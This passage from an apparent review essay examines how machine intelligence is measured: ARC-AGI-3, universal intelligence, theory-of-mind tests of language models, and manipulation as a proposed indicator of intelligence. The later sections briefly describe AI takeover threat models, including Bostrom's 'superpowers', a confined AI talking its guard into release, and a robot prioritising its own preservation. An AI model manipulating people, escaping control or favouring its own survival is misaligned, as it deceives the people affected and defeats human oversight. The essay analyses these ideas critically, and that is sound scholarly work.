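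The action count also leaves out most of what Chollet wanted to divide by, because it covers a model's experience within a game but not its training beforehand. If developers had trained Astra on a million similar games, Chollet's formula would lower its score, but the action count wouldn't change. People also bring decades of experience to the test, and nobody has worked out how much of that experience, or of a model's training, is relevant. Astra's low action counts therefore don't establish that it is more intelligent than the testers by Chollet's definition.

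The score also excludes the cost of thinking. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that ARC, like other pattern puzzles, may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Researchers could check whether models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 also learn unfamiliar office software or a new laboratory procedure with little practice. Without such evidence, a high score can't confirm a claim to AGI, although a low score can refute one.

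ARC Prize accepts that its target changes, and describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between machines and people. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Releasing new versions is reasonable for researchers who want to find weaknesses. But if they can always design another version, passing the current one can't be a criterion of human-level intelligence.

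### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that needs no human baseline. They had summarised about 70 definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

- π is the agent, the system whose intelligence is in question.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
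- Σ_μ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer program could produce.
- V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. An agent that earns 0.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.094, even though its average reward is higher. Without unequal weights, every agent would get the same score, because for any environment that rewards a choice, there is another that punishes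 it.

The formula applies to a person, a robot or a Martian without favouring human ways of thinking, whereas Chollet's test deliberately uses the knowledge that people start with. But nobody can calculate Υ, because the sum is infinite and no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. Υ also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Even if a tester could calculate Υ for a machine, they would also need its value for people to tell whether the machine had reached human level.

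José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe identified another problem in 2010. Testing social ability requires an environment that contains other intelligent beings, and such an environment needs a long program. If the shortest such program has a million bits, the environment's weight is 2^(−1,000,000), which has about 301,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. A game with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. There are vastly more long programs than short ones, but only a tiny fraction of the long ones would contain anybody intelligent. An agent hopeless at cooperation, negotiation and deception could therefore still get a very high score.

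Practical tests that generate environments at random have the same weakness, since they will almost never produce an intelligent character. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that testers have to put other agents into the environments themselves. Alexander objects in *Extended subdomains* that randomly chosen agents would hardly ever be intelligent, and that deliberately building intelligent ones is almost as hard as building an AGI. He argues that any collection of simple tests has this problem. ARC-AGI-3 seems to have it too, since a guard patrolling a maze there follows a short fixed script.

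Alexander's solution is to let the test run a copy of the system it is testing. A program for a game with an intelligent partner is long if it has to include the partner, but hardly longer than the game itself if the partner is a copy of the system, because the system supplies the intelligence. He proves that any procedure for building a test around a given agent can be turned into a single test of about the same complexity, with the copy in the agent's place.

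Alexander's example is rock-paper-scissors. The test creates a copy of the agent to be its opponent. After each round, the copy learns from the result twice, while the agent learns from it in the usual way. The two can develop different habits, so the agent has to anticipate an opponent that no longer behaves as it does. Alexander answers the objection that playing against oneself isn't social by arguing that a copy with different training needn't share the agent's memories or personality.

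This fix adds an intelligent partner to a simple test, but it makes the scores hard to compare. In a contest between equally trained copies of a system, each side should win about half the time, however capable the system is. Cooperative tasks avoid this problem, but copies may succeed only because they share a habit. For example, two robots that always keep left will pass each other in a corridor, but they may collide with a person who keeps right.

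People can't take the test, because nobody can run a copy of a person to see what that person would do in any situation. Alexander notes that even a genetic clone would lack the person's lifetime of learning. His tests could compare the social abilities of machines with one another, but not with those of people.

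## Testing whether a machine understands other people

To compare a machine's social abilities with people's, researchers mostly use tests that psychologists wrote for children and patients. Each test covers only part of social cognition, which Burnell and colleagues define as the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately in social situations.

An exchange between two flatmates can illustrate the parts of understanding other people. Ben comes home to a sink full of dishes and says "Busy day?" in a flat voice. Ana needs to notice that he is annoyed (reading emotion), realise he doesn't know she has been ill in bed (tracking beliefs), and work out that he wants her to wash up (inferring intentions). She also needs to know that it would be rude to answer with a list of his faults (following norms). They negotiate if they draw up a rota, and cooperate if they both keep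 to it.

People can be good at some of these things and bad at others. A confidence trickster, for example, may read emotions very well and ignore most norms. A high score on one is therefore weak evidence about the rest. Yet *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, found that most of the work relied on one kind of test, the false-belief test.

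### How a false-belief story works

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced false-belief stories for children in 1983. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses one about a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. Then John comes home and wants to play with the cat.

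In a simple test story, John leaves a cat in a basket, and the cat is then moved to a box without his knowledge. A reader can say that the cat is in the box just by following the story. Predicting that John will look in the basket also requires tracking his belief, since it differs from what the reader knows to be true.

A machine could still answer "basket" just by assuming that people in such stories are always wrong. Testers can catch this with a control story in which John watches Mark move the cat.

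| Reader's method | John is away during the move | John watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks what John has seen | basket (right) | box (right) |
| Names the cat's real location | box (wrong) | box (right) |
| Assumes that John is wrong | basket (right) | basket (wrong) |

In the other common type of story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

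### The dispute over language models

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released the first version of *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of the false-belief tasks, about as well as children aged three and a half. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, performed at about the level of nine-year-olds. Nobody had designed the models to do this. Kosinski suggested that the ability might be a by-product of learning language, because stories are full of characters who believe different things.

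Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested the same model, GPT-3.5, on slightly changed versions of two of the stories. The changes removed the reason for the false belief, but the model still predicted a false belief.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
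| Sam can't read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The basket and box become a glass chest and a transparent box | John thinks the cat is in the chest | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | in the basket | 97% |
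| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | in the basket | 99% |

The wording of the question mattered too. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 usually completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", but more often completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn". An accidental double space in the story was enough to change the second answer to "chocolate".

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, even though its average is about 99%.

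Kosinski had argued that either the models had theory of mind or psychologists should reconsider the tests they had used on children for decades. Ullman rejected both options. He argued that a test can be valid for people but misleading for machines, because an examiner can reasonably consider how each is likely to arrive at its answers.

Kosinski then made the study much stricter. The revised version has 40 tasks, based on stories written in 2021 by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. Each task consists of a false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. The model has to answer two questions about each of the eight stories, and it fails the task if it gets any of the 16 answers wrong.

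GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and then to 20% when he added the controls, so most of its early success came from something other than tracking beliefs. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. That is a strong result under this rule, because a model that answered 98% of the questions correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would solve only about 72% of the tasks.

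Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds is rough because the children's figures are averages from 178 earlier studies, most of which scored answers less strictly than he did. If anything, his stricter scoring puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

He also replied to Ullman that a wrong answer can have causes unrelated to theory of mind. Poor children once failed a question on an intelligence test because they had never heard the word "regatta". Similarly, GPT-3.5 may have understood beliefs but not transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for this by altering the transparent-bag story a little at a time. Their results suggest that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

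This explanation lets us keep the claim that such a model can reason about beliefs, but it doesn't make the model much better at understanding people. To predict what John believes, a model has to know what he can see. A babysitter who understood what beliefs are, but didn't realise that children can see through glass, would think that biscuits in a glass jar were hidden from them.

### Hints, irony and embarrassing remarks

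False beliefs are only one of the things people work out about each other. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with those of 250 people on five kinds of test. Each model took each test 15 times, in separate chats. The researchers also wrote new questions for the four tests whose text was public, in case the models had memorised the old ones.

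The hinting test covers indirect requests, such as when someone near a closed window says it's a bit hot, hoping that somebody else will open it. The "strange stories" cover things like white lies, misunderstandings and double bluffs.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | near perfect, like people | near perfect, like people | near perfect, like people |
| Irony | better than people | worse | worse |
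| Hinting | better than people | no clear difference | worse |
| Strange stories | better than people | no clear difference | worse |
| Faux pas | worse than people | worse | better than people |

The last row is odd because LLaMA2-70B was otherwise the weakest model. A faux pas is a remark someone makes without realising it will hurt. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The reader has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

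The right answer to this question is "no" in every story, so a model that always gives that answer gets full marks. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2-70B's lead proved illusory, and they suspect it was biased towards answering "no". GPT-4, by contrast, recognised that Jill would be hurt but usually replied that the story didn't give enough information to tell what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Its low score had come from caution about giving a definite answer, not from an inability to work out what Lisa was thinking.

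The same researchers gave altered stories like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that the changes wouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind. Some of the stories may mislead people by keeping phrases from the original. The one with the glass chest still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. Many people fail such stories too, so testers need human scores on the altered stories before they can treat failure as evidence against a machine.

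### Newer models and the altered stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several models that produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. These models made almost no mistakes on the standard false-belief stories and did very well on the strange stories. Because newer models might have seen Ullman's altered stories in training, the researchers wrote new stories with his alterations and asked two questions about each.

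| Model | Five other alterations (10 points) | Transparent containers (2 points) | "On" instead of "in" (2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The models handled most of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on, but they still had trouble with two. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, where Adu could see it as soon as he came back. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

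De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude's comment suggests another explanation, that it recognised a familiar plot and stopped checking the details. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by adding a sentence saying that the flower is in plain view. If the model then answered correctly, its earlier mistake came from failing to picture the scene, but if it still chose the chest, it was probably following the old plot. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because there is only one story for each alteration.

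Reasoning seems to make the models more reliable without giving them a new kind of ability. Without reasoning, Claude once answered that Jake would believe a box held shoes, although Jake had filled it with toys and written the false label. When asked why, Claude corrected itself, so it evidently could work out the answer but hadn't done so the first time.

### Emotions

Tests of emotional understanding often use short stories too. In an emotion attribution task, the reader names what a character feels. Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, gave ChatGPT such a task to compare its style of answering with that of different groups of people, including people with autism. The comparison is partly about whether ChatGPT is humanlike. Two groups can get the same number of answers right and still make different mistakes.

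Strachan and colleagues' result for the story about Jill's curtains shows that GPT-4 could tell from a written story when somebody would be hurt. Noticing this in person is harder, because no writer has already picked out the relevant facts. Jill's face might have shown that she was hurt, or she might have hidden it well.

Tests of emotional understanding also depend on someone's opinion of the right answer. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, a boy who is cleaning the kitchen opens a cupboard, and a bag of flour falls out and bursts. His father walks in and exclaims how clean everything is. The answer key classes this as sarcasm. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the flour yet. That is unlikely in a kitchen covered in flour, but conceivable, and a single mark for sarcasm doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the father or misjudged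 how noticeable the flour would be.

### Predicting people and responding to them

*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. A tutor who realises that a pupil doesn't understand fractions but carries on with algebra anyway shows the first but not the second. Most tests measure only literal theory of mind, on the assumption that anybody who can predict people will use the prediction. That is usually a safe assumption about people, but not about language models.

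One example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock for 100 rounds. A win scores 1 point, a draw 0, and a loss −1. The best strategy is to play paper every time, which earns 1 point a round. A player who uses all three moves equally often averages 0 and so has a "regret" of 1 point a round, the difference between the best possible average score and the player's own.

LLaMA-2 70B predicted its opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05 a round, but its actual regret was 0.97, hardly better than random play. A simple program that tried out the moves and learned which earned the most points had a regret of 0.08. Playing all three moves equally often is the safest strategy against a clever stranger, but it makes little sense against someone who has played rock fifty times in a row.

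These were models from 2023 and early 2024, but researchers still worry about the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, calls it the "knowing-doing gap". *DialToM* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests separately whether a model can infer people's mental states in a conversation and whether it can use them to predict how the conversation will go.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having them create a false belief by moving people and objects, instead of reading about one in a story. Suppose the goal is for Olivia to believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is in the drawer. The model can bring Olivia into the room, put the clock in the cupboard, send her out, and then move the clock to the drawer. If it moves the clock before she leaves, she will know where it is.

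The researchers also turned each goal into a story with questions, which let them compare answering and acting on the same material. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, the models had these success rates:

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | below 1% |
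| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked first on questions alone, but GPT-5 did more than twice as well as Gemini at acting. Three of the models were much worse at acting than at answering questions, but GPT-5 showed no such gap and even completed 74 tasks after failing the matching questions. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that tasks of this kind may have become easier because developers train models to act as agents.

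Forty people from Prolific also did the acting tasks. GPT-5 clearly outperformed them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well. The people had all passed two easy qualifying tasks, which screened out anyone who couldn't work the controls. But they used a mouse and a picture of the rooms, whereas the models worked from text.

GPT-5's success rate also varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues take this as a sign that its performance may not reflect one general ability. This evidence is weak because each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, and chance alone could produce much of the variation.

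The characters in this test are easy to direct because they go wherever the model sends them and never wonder why. A real person in Olivia's position might ask why she had to leave the room, or might come back early.

### Role-play with a partner

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) tests how models interact with partners who have their own goals. Two players each receive a character, a situation and a private goal. In one example, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair and aims to get $90, while the buyer aims to pay $80. The players alternate for up to 20 turns, speaking, gesturing or acting in writing. There are 90 situations, some cooperative and some competitive, and 40 characters with their own jobs, values and secrets.

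A judge scores each player on seven dimensions:

- achieving the goal (0 to 10)
- behaving believably and in character (0 to 10)
- gaining useful knowledge (0 to 10)
- keeping secrets (−10 to 0)
- the effect on the relationship (−5 to 5)
- keeping to social rules and the law (−10 to 0)
- financial benefit (−5 to 5)

The overall score is the average, so a player can get a better deal and still score lower. Suppose one buyer gets the chair for $80 by insulting the seller, and scores 10, 8, 4, 0, −3, −4 and 3 in the order of the list, for an average of about 2.6. Another buyer pays $85 and parts on good terms, scoring 6, 8, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 2, for an average of about 3.1. Whether the second buyer has more social ability depends on how much a friendly parting is worth, and weighting the scores equally sets that value without justifying it.

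People also played some of the hardest situations. In these, GPT-4, the best of the four models, achieved its goals significantly less often than people did. Zhou and colleagues report that the models were easily influenced by their partners and sometimes gave away secrets. The models date from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to current ones.

Each episode also starts afresh, which is a more basic limitation. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) describes a version in which players go through many episodes and can draw on earlier ones. Models with a simple form of memory achieved less and less of their goals as the episodes went on, while people did consistently well. A model that negotiates well with a stranger may therefore do badly with someone it has dealt with thirty times.

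### Other explanations for a good score

New stories alone don't rule out memorisation. A model that has read hundreds of false-belief stories can recognise the plot when a flower replaces the cat. Controls help more, because the familiar answer is wrong in them. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends going further by borrowing methods from the study of animals, where researchers have done a great deal of work to distinguish theory of mind from learned associations. Slater and colleagues used a program to generate their tasks and track what each character had seen, which let them produce many arrangements that no author had written.

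SOTOPIA scores have a different weakness, because GPT-4 is usually the judge. Its ratings were a reasonable substitute for human ratings of whether players achieved their goals. For keeping secrets, though, its ratings and the human ones correlated at only 0.22 when models were playing. The human judges agreed with one another only moderately, so some of their disagreement with GPT-4 reflects how hard it is to rate a conversation. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) describes using GPT-4's ratings to train better social agents. If GPT-4 rates long, polite apologies highly, a model trained this way will learn to apologise at length, and its score will rise whether or not people like it any better.

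Human judges also have tastes, which differ between cultures. The answer to the cat story depends only on what John saw, so it should be the same everywhere. The answer to the curtain story also depends on a rule about how frankly friends may speak. A reader from a place where close friends are expected to be blunt might see nothing wrong with Lisa's remark, and would lose a mark for that answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes a call for tests in more languages, but a translated story can still depend on the original author's manners. It would be better to ask people in each country and give each answer credit in proportion to how many of them choose it.

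### A more convincing test

A test of human-level social ability would have to use real people as partners and last long enough for them to form an opinion of the machine. For example, testers could recruit groups of volunteers and give each group three months to organise a local festival, helped by a coordinator they deal with only in writing. Some groups would get an experienced human coordinator and others a machine. The members would want different things, so the coordinator would have to negotiate, settle quarrels and remember what somebody asked for two months earlier.

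Testers could measure success by whether the festival took place on terms the members accepted, and whether the members would work with the coordinator again. Every week they could also ask the coordinator what each member believed and wanted, then check the answers against what the members had said in private. Together, these measures would test both literal and functional theory of mind. A third set of groups, coordinated by a simple program that only sent reminders, would show how much the volunteers could manage without any social skill from the coordinator.

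The members shouldn't know whether their coordinator is a person or a machine, or prejudice could determine the result. However, the testers would have to warn everyone beforehand that it might be a machine. They would also need to repeat the experiment in several countries, and test separately whether the machine can read faces and voices.

Such a test would be expensive. Suppose human coordinators succeed with 80% of their groups and machines with 60%. An experiment with 30 human-led groups and 30 machine-led groups would fail to detect this difference about six times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the testers would need about 80 groups of each kind, and each group would spend three months organising a festival. A model can answer a thousand test questions in an afternoon.

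## Why the ability to manipulate people is proposed as an indicator

Some researchers treat the ability to manipulate people as an indicator of advanced intelligence in a machine, because a manipulator has to work out what someone wants and change course when they object. Coordinating volunteers at a festival takes the same skills. Manipulation is also practical to test because testers can see whether an attempt worked, for example by checking whether the target handed over money.

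### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Deception is leading people to believe something false to influence them. Suppose a landlord uses a chatbot to get a tenant, Paul, out of a flat that Paul has a right to keep until December.

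| What the chatbot does | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| truthfully describes a cheaper flat near his daughter | fair persuasion |
| tells him that his lease ends in June | manipulation by deception |
| writes late at night, when he is lonely, that his late wife hated the flat, which is true | manipulation without deception |
| threatens to turn off his heating | coercion, which isn't persuasion |

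Some writers use "persuasion" only for fair methods. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, also uses it for unfair ones, because people and AI systems trying to change somebody's mind usually mix the two. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, in which a system uses relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, in which it exploits biases or misrepresents information.

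If the chatbot mentions the new flat's low rent but not its damp walls, Paul gets the wrong impression even though every sentence is true. The review gives this selective use of facts as an example of an in-between case, where there may be no clear line. It is much easier for testers to record whether Paul moved out than to decide whether the chatbot manipulated him.

The ability to manipulate people is different from the tendency to do it. One chatbot might be able to persuade someone to give up their flat but never try, while another tries every day and fails. The argument for using manipulation as an indicator concerns ability, so observing a system in ordinary use isn't enough. Testers have to instruct it to try to manipulate people, and even then a low score may mean only that its developers trained it to refuse.

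### The argument for the indicator

The argument has four premises, though people who make it often leave the last one unstated:

1. To steer unwilling people toward a goal, a system has to work out what they believe and want, plan several steps ahead, and adapt when they resist.
2. People differ from one another and learn to recognise tricks, so a fixed set of tricks stops working.
3. A system that succeeds with many different people must therefore have all of these abilities at once.
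4. A system with all of these abilities probably has most of the others that make up general intelligence.

In Paul's case, the chatbot would have to find out that he misses his daughter and dreads the cost of moving. It might offer to pay for the van, then suggest seeing the new flat on a day when his daughter is free. If Paul replies that he could never give up his garden, it needs a different plan. None of this will work on the next tenant, who has no children and knows a good lawyer.

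The fourth premise is the hardest to support. Without it, success shows only that the system has strong social skills, which belong to just one of the ten faculties in Burnell and colleagues' scheme. A person who can plan a long deception can probably also plan a holiday or follow a contract, but this may not be true of a machine, and other tests designed for humans have the same problem.

### Clever apes with easy lives

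Psychologists connected manipulation with intelligence long before language models existed. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes are so much cleverer than their daily lives seem to require. Apes solve difficult reasoning problems in laboratories, but the wild gorillas Humphrey watched for two months did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying one another.

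Humphrey argued that apes need their intelligence to deal with other apes. He suggested that Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. An animal that wants to change another's behaviour faces a partner who reacts, so both must be ready to change tactics, as in chess. If each side has three options in every exchange, one exchange can go nine ways and a series of four can go 6,561 ways. No animal can learn all of these in advance, so it has to look ahead.

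He also thought this competition would reinforce itself. If cleverer animals outwit their companions and have more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals and needs still more intelligence to succeed.

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, named in a 1988 book by Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, holds that the difficulties of living in a group contributed greatly to the evolution of intelligence. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, stresses that the hypothesis covers friendships, alliances and making up after fights as well as deceit. In one case of deceit, a young monkey saw an adult with good food and screamed. His mother, who outranked the adult, chased the adult away, and he got the food.

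The evidence from brains is mixed. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* reports that primate species that deceive more often tend to have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social behaviour correlates with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body.

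Researchers disagree about which measure matters more. Byrne considers the absolute number of brain cells and connections a better guide to intellectual power. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara report that ecology now appears to predict brain size better than social life does in both primates and carnivores. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) conclude that both factors matter. The two may also depend on each other. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) links larger brains to larger groups, but finds that brains could grow significantly only in species that ate more fruit.

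Outside the primates, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, a study of the group that includes octopuses and squid, found no such role for social life. Byrne points out that even among primates, great apes show some understanding of what others know, while monkeys that live in larger groups don't seem to. Apes stand out more for their technical skill in getting and preparing food. He concludes that the hypothesis can't fully explain why some animals are more intelligent than others.

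Even if the hypothesis were well confirmed, it would explain only how intelligence evolved in animals, and language models did not evolve by competing for food in groups. Only Humphrey's account of what it takes to outmanoeuvre an opponent who reacts also applies to machines, and the animal research casts some doubt on that account too.

Byrne thinks animals can learn most of their deceptions from lucky coincidences. The young monkey may once have screamed because an adult had really frightened him, then found himself alone with the food. To repeat the trick, he needs a good memory and the ability to learn fast, but he doesn't need to understand what his mother believes. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, found that macaques hide their matings by keeping their distance from others rather than by getting out of sight, which doesn't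 require understanding what another monkey can see.

A machine could also learn which messages get results without forming any representation of what people believe. Testers could check for this as they do with false-belief stories, by changing the situation so that the familiar trick no longer works. If the monkey still screams when his mother is too far away to hear, he probably isn't thinking about what she knows.

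### Evidence of intelligence and grounds for concern

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave manipulation a prominent place in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he was making a different point. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

- improving its own intelligence
- planning to achieve distant goals
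- social manipulation
- hacking
- developing technology
- making money

Social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wanted. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) describes the skills involved as social and psychological modelling, manipulation and rhetoric. Bostrom counts social manipulation as a superpower only if the AI's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

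His claim is about power, and it doesn't imply that a good manipulator has general intelligence. In the same chapter, he allows for AI systems with very uneven skills. For example, he suggests that a system good at AI research might use that skill to give itself social skills it lacked.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a dangerous AI would need people's help until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, because people would have to supply its electricity and hardware and do any other manual work. It might persuade a dictator to do what it wants in return for technology or political advantage. People have explored this worry in role-playing games where one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, who plays its guard, to let it out.

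Manipulation can be a reason for concern without being evidence of general intelligence. A program that sends the same lie to fifty million voters the night before an election might change the result without understanding any of them, and governments would have good reason to stop it. Conversely, a system that can persuade a frightened man to see a dentist, after his family has failed for years, may have considerable social intelligence, and most people would welcome the outcome. Evidence that machines can change minds is therefore a stronger reason for concern than for believing that AGI has arrived.

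### The Shepherd Test

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) proposed the Shepherd Test in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*. It judges a very advanced system by how it treats less capable agents. They modelled it on how people treat animals, which they breed, train, love and eat. To domesticate animals, people had to understand their behaviour and plan over the long term. Bouneffouf and colleagues think that an AI crosses a dangerous threshold when it can handle weaker agents in a similar way.

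One example is a household robot that shares a home with a robot vacuum cleaner, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a mechanical pet. The household robot is rewarded only for keeping the home clean, safe and energy-efficient. Testers watch whether it frees the vacuum cleaner when the vacuum gets stuck, restricts the toy's movements to reduce noise, or keeps the pet away from the charger. They also ask the household robot to justify its actions.

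The robot receives four scores between 0 and 1. Bouneffouf and colleagues changed the scores between the 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026, *The Shepherd Test*:

| 2025 preprint | Published version |
|---|---|
| using weaker agents for its own goals | using weaker agents for its own goals |
| controlling what they do | manipulating them for its own benefit |
| caring for them without direct benefit | caring for them without direct benefit |
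| giving priority to its own preservation | quality of its ethical reasoning about them |

In the preprint, a system passes if every score reaches its threshold. The thresholds for use, control and self-preservation are far above 0.5, and the one for care lies between two limits. A simple controller that follows fixed rules could meet these conditions. It could send the vacuum cleaner wherever there is most dirt, switch the other devices on and off, return to its charger when its battery falls below 20%, and free the toy robot once an hour. Bouneffouf and colleagues wouldn't count this, because they require behaviour that comes from the system's own understanding, but the scores alone wouldn't exclude it.

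A highly intelligent robot could also fail by leaving the other machines alone. It would get low scores for use and control even if it knew exactly how to exploit those machines, because the scores measure what a system tends to do. The published version calls three of the four scores measures of "propensity" and has no pass mark. It suggests using the results to decide which system to trust with a task. That is a sensible use for the scores, but it doesn't make them a measure of intelligence.

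The published version still describes the ability to care for, exploit or justify using weaker agents as "a strong indicator of general intelligence". Its reasoning is close to the four-premise argument. A system must model the beliefs, preferences and vulnerabilities of others, build a strategy on that model, and evaluate the strategy by some ethical standard. Bouneffouf and colleagues call this "moral manipulation". The term is broader than manipulation in the usual sense because it covers any influence by an agent aware of the ethical implications, including a conscientious schoolteacher's influence on students.

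Weaker agents are also easier to manage than equals. A sheepdog's ability to steer fifty sheep through a gate is not evidence that it could manipulate people. A test of human-level ability therefore needs targets who are about as clever as people, and preferably are people. Bouneffouf and colleagues offer the test as a conceptual proposal, with no results from real systems.

### Manipulation without much intelligence

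Simple systems influence huge numbers of people. Suppose an advertising program shows each of two adverts to a million people, and 1.0% click on one while 1.3% click on the other. The program then shows the more successful advert to another eight million people and gets 24,000 more clicks than the other advert would have got. It does this by comparing two click rates, without any information about what people believe.

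Frauds can be even simpler. If a swindler sends the same email to ten million people and one in 100,000 pays, he has 100 victims. A flower can deceive without a mind. *Catch me if you can*, a study of deception in mice, describes a daisy with spots that look like female bee flies. Males pollinate the plant when they try to mate with the spots.

These cases refute the idea that influencing many people is enough to show general intelligence. They also weaken the premise that fixed tricks eventually stop working. The psychologist Robert Cialdini described seven principles of influence, including scarcity and the pressure to return a favour. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* reports solid support for some of the seven and fragile evidence for others. A website can use scarcity by telling every visitor that only two rooms are left, which doesn't require knowing who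 the visitor is.

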